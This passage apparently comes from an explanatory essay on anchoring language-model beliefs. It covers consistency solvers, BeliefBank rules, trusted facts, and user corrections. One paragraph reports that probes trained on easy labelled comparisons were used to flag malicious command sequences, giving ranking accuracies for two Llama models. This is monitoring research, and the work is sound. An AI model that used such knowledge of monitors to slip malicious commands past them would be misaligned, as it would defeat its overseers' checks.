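Working out the consequences of the trusted claims seems to have helped, though accuracy varied by several points between runs. Using the model's own statements gave higher accuracy, but there were far more of them, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of trust. Adding the trusted claims to those statements raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, less than the variation between runs.

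CREAK is a favourable test for working without trusted facts, because the model already answered 71.7% of its questions correctly. Twenty claims on assorted subjects are also unlikely to address any particular misconception.

The same method works on false starting points. Akyürek and colleagues also use it to update models, and most of their tests of updating use invented facts, such as that country music originated in the United Kingdom. From this, the model generates the claim that the UK is famous for country music, and it is then trained on both. This is the right behaviour for a method that spreads new information, but it shows that the consequences are no more reliable than the fact they come from.

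### What can anchor a set of beliefs

The model needs information whose errors are independent of its own. In the earlier example, ten agreeing answers were right only 76% of the time because the model might have a misconception. Agreement from an independent source that is right 80% of the time would raise this to about 93%.

A trusted fact can do this if it concerns the right topic. Suppose a reference book states that a river delta is not a reservoir, and the solver must treat this as true. The rule about deltas no longer applies, so the solver keeps the model's correct answer that deltas can't always provide fresh water. But it also keeps the belief that reservoirs can always provide it, which could still lead to a wrong answer about tropical seas.

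Outside rules, like those in BeliefBank, can help even when they don't contain the false premise. Suppose someone adds a rule, with a weight of 0.8, that a place seawater can flood can't always provide fresh water, and the model affirms with a confidence of 0.9 that seawater can flood deltas. Overturning the correct answer now carries a penalty of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The solver instead breaks the original rule, for a penalty of 0.8, and the answer stays right. But the solver also keeps both false premises, and the rule it breaks is valid.

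A person who corrects a premise, as TeachMe's users did, can aim at the mistake directly, but has to know about deltas.

Labels for easy questions may help where nobody knows the answers to the hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple labelled comparisons, then used it to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. With the larger of two Llama models, the probe ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time. No method that learned from unlabelled commands exceeded 75% when at least 99% of those commands were safe. With the smaller model, the probe's score was only 67%. Combining easy labels with a search for consistency helped only sometimes on the other tests.

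People can also check a sample of the results. Wen and colleagues say their method would still need people to confirm that a model interprets its instructions as intended. Checking the labels on a few dozen carefully researched statements could reveal whether they follow political leaning instead of accuracy, provided the statements include true and false claims from each side.
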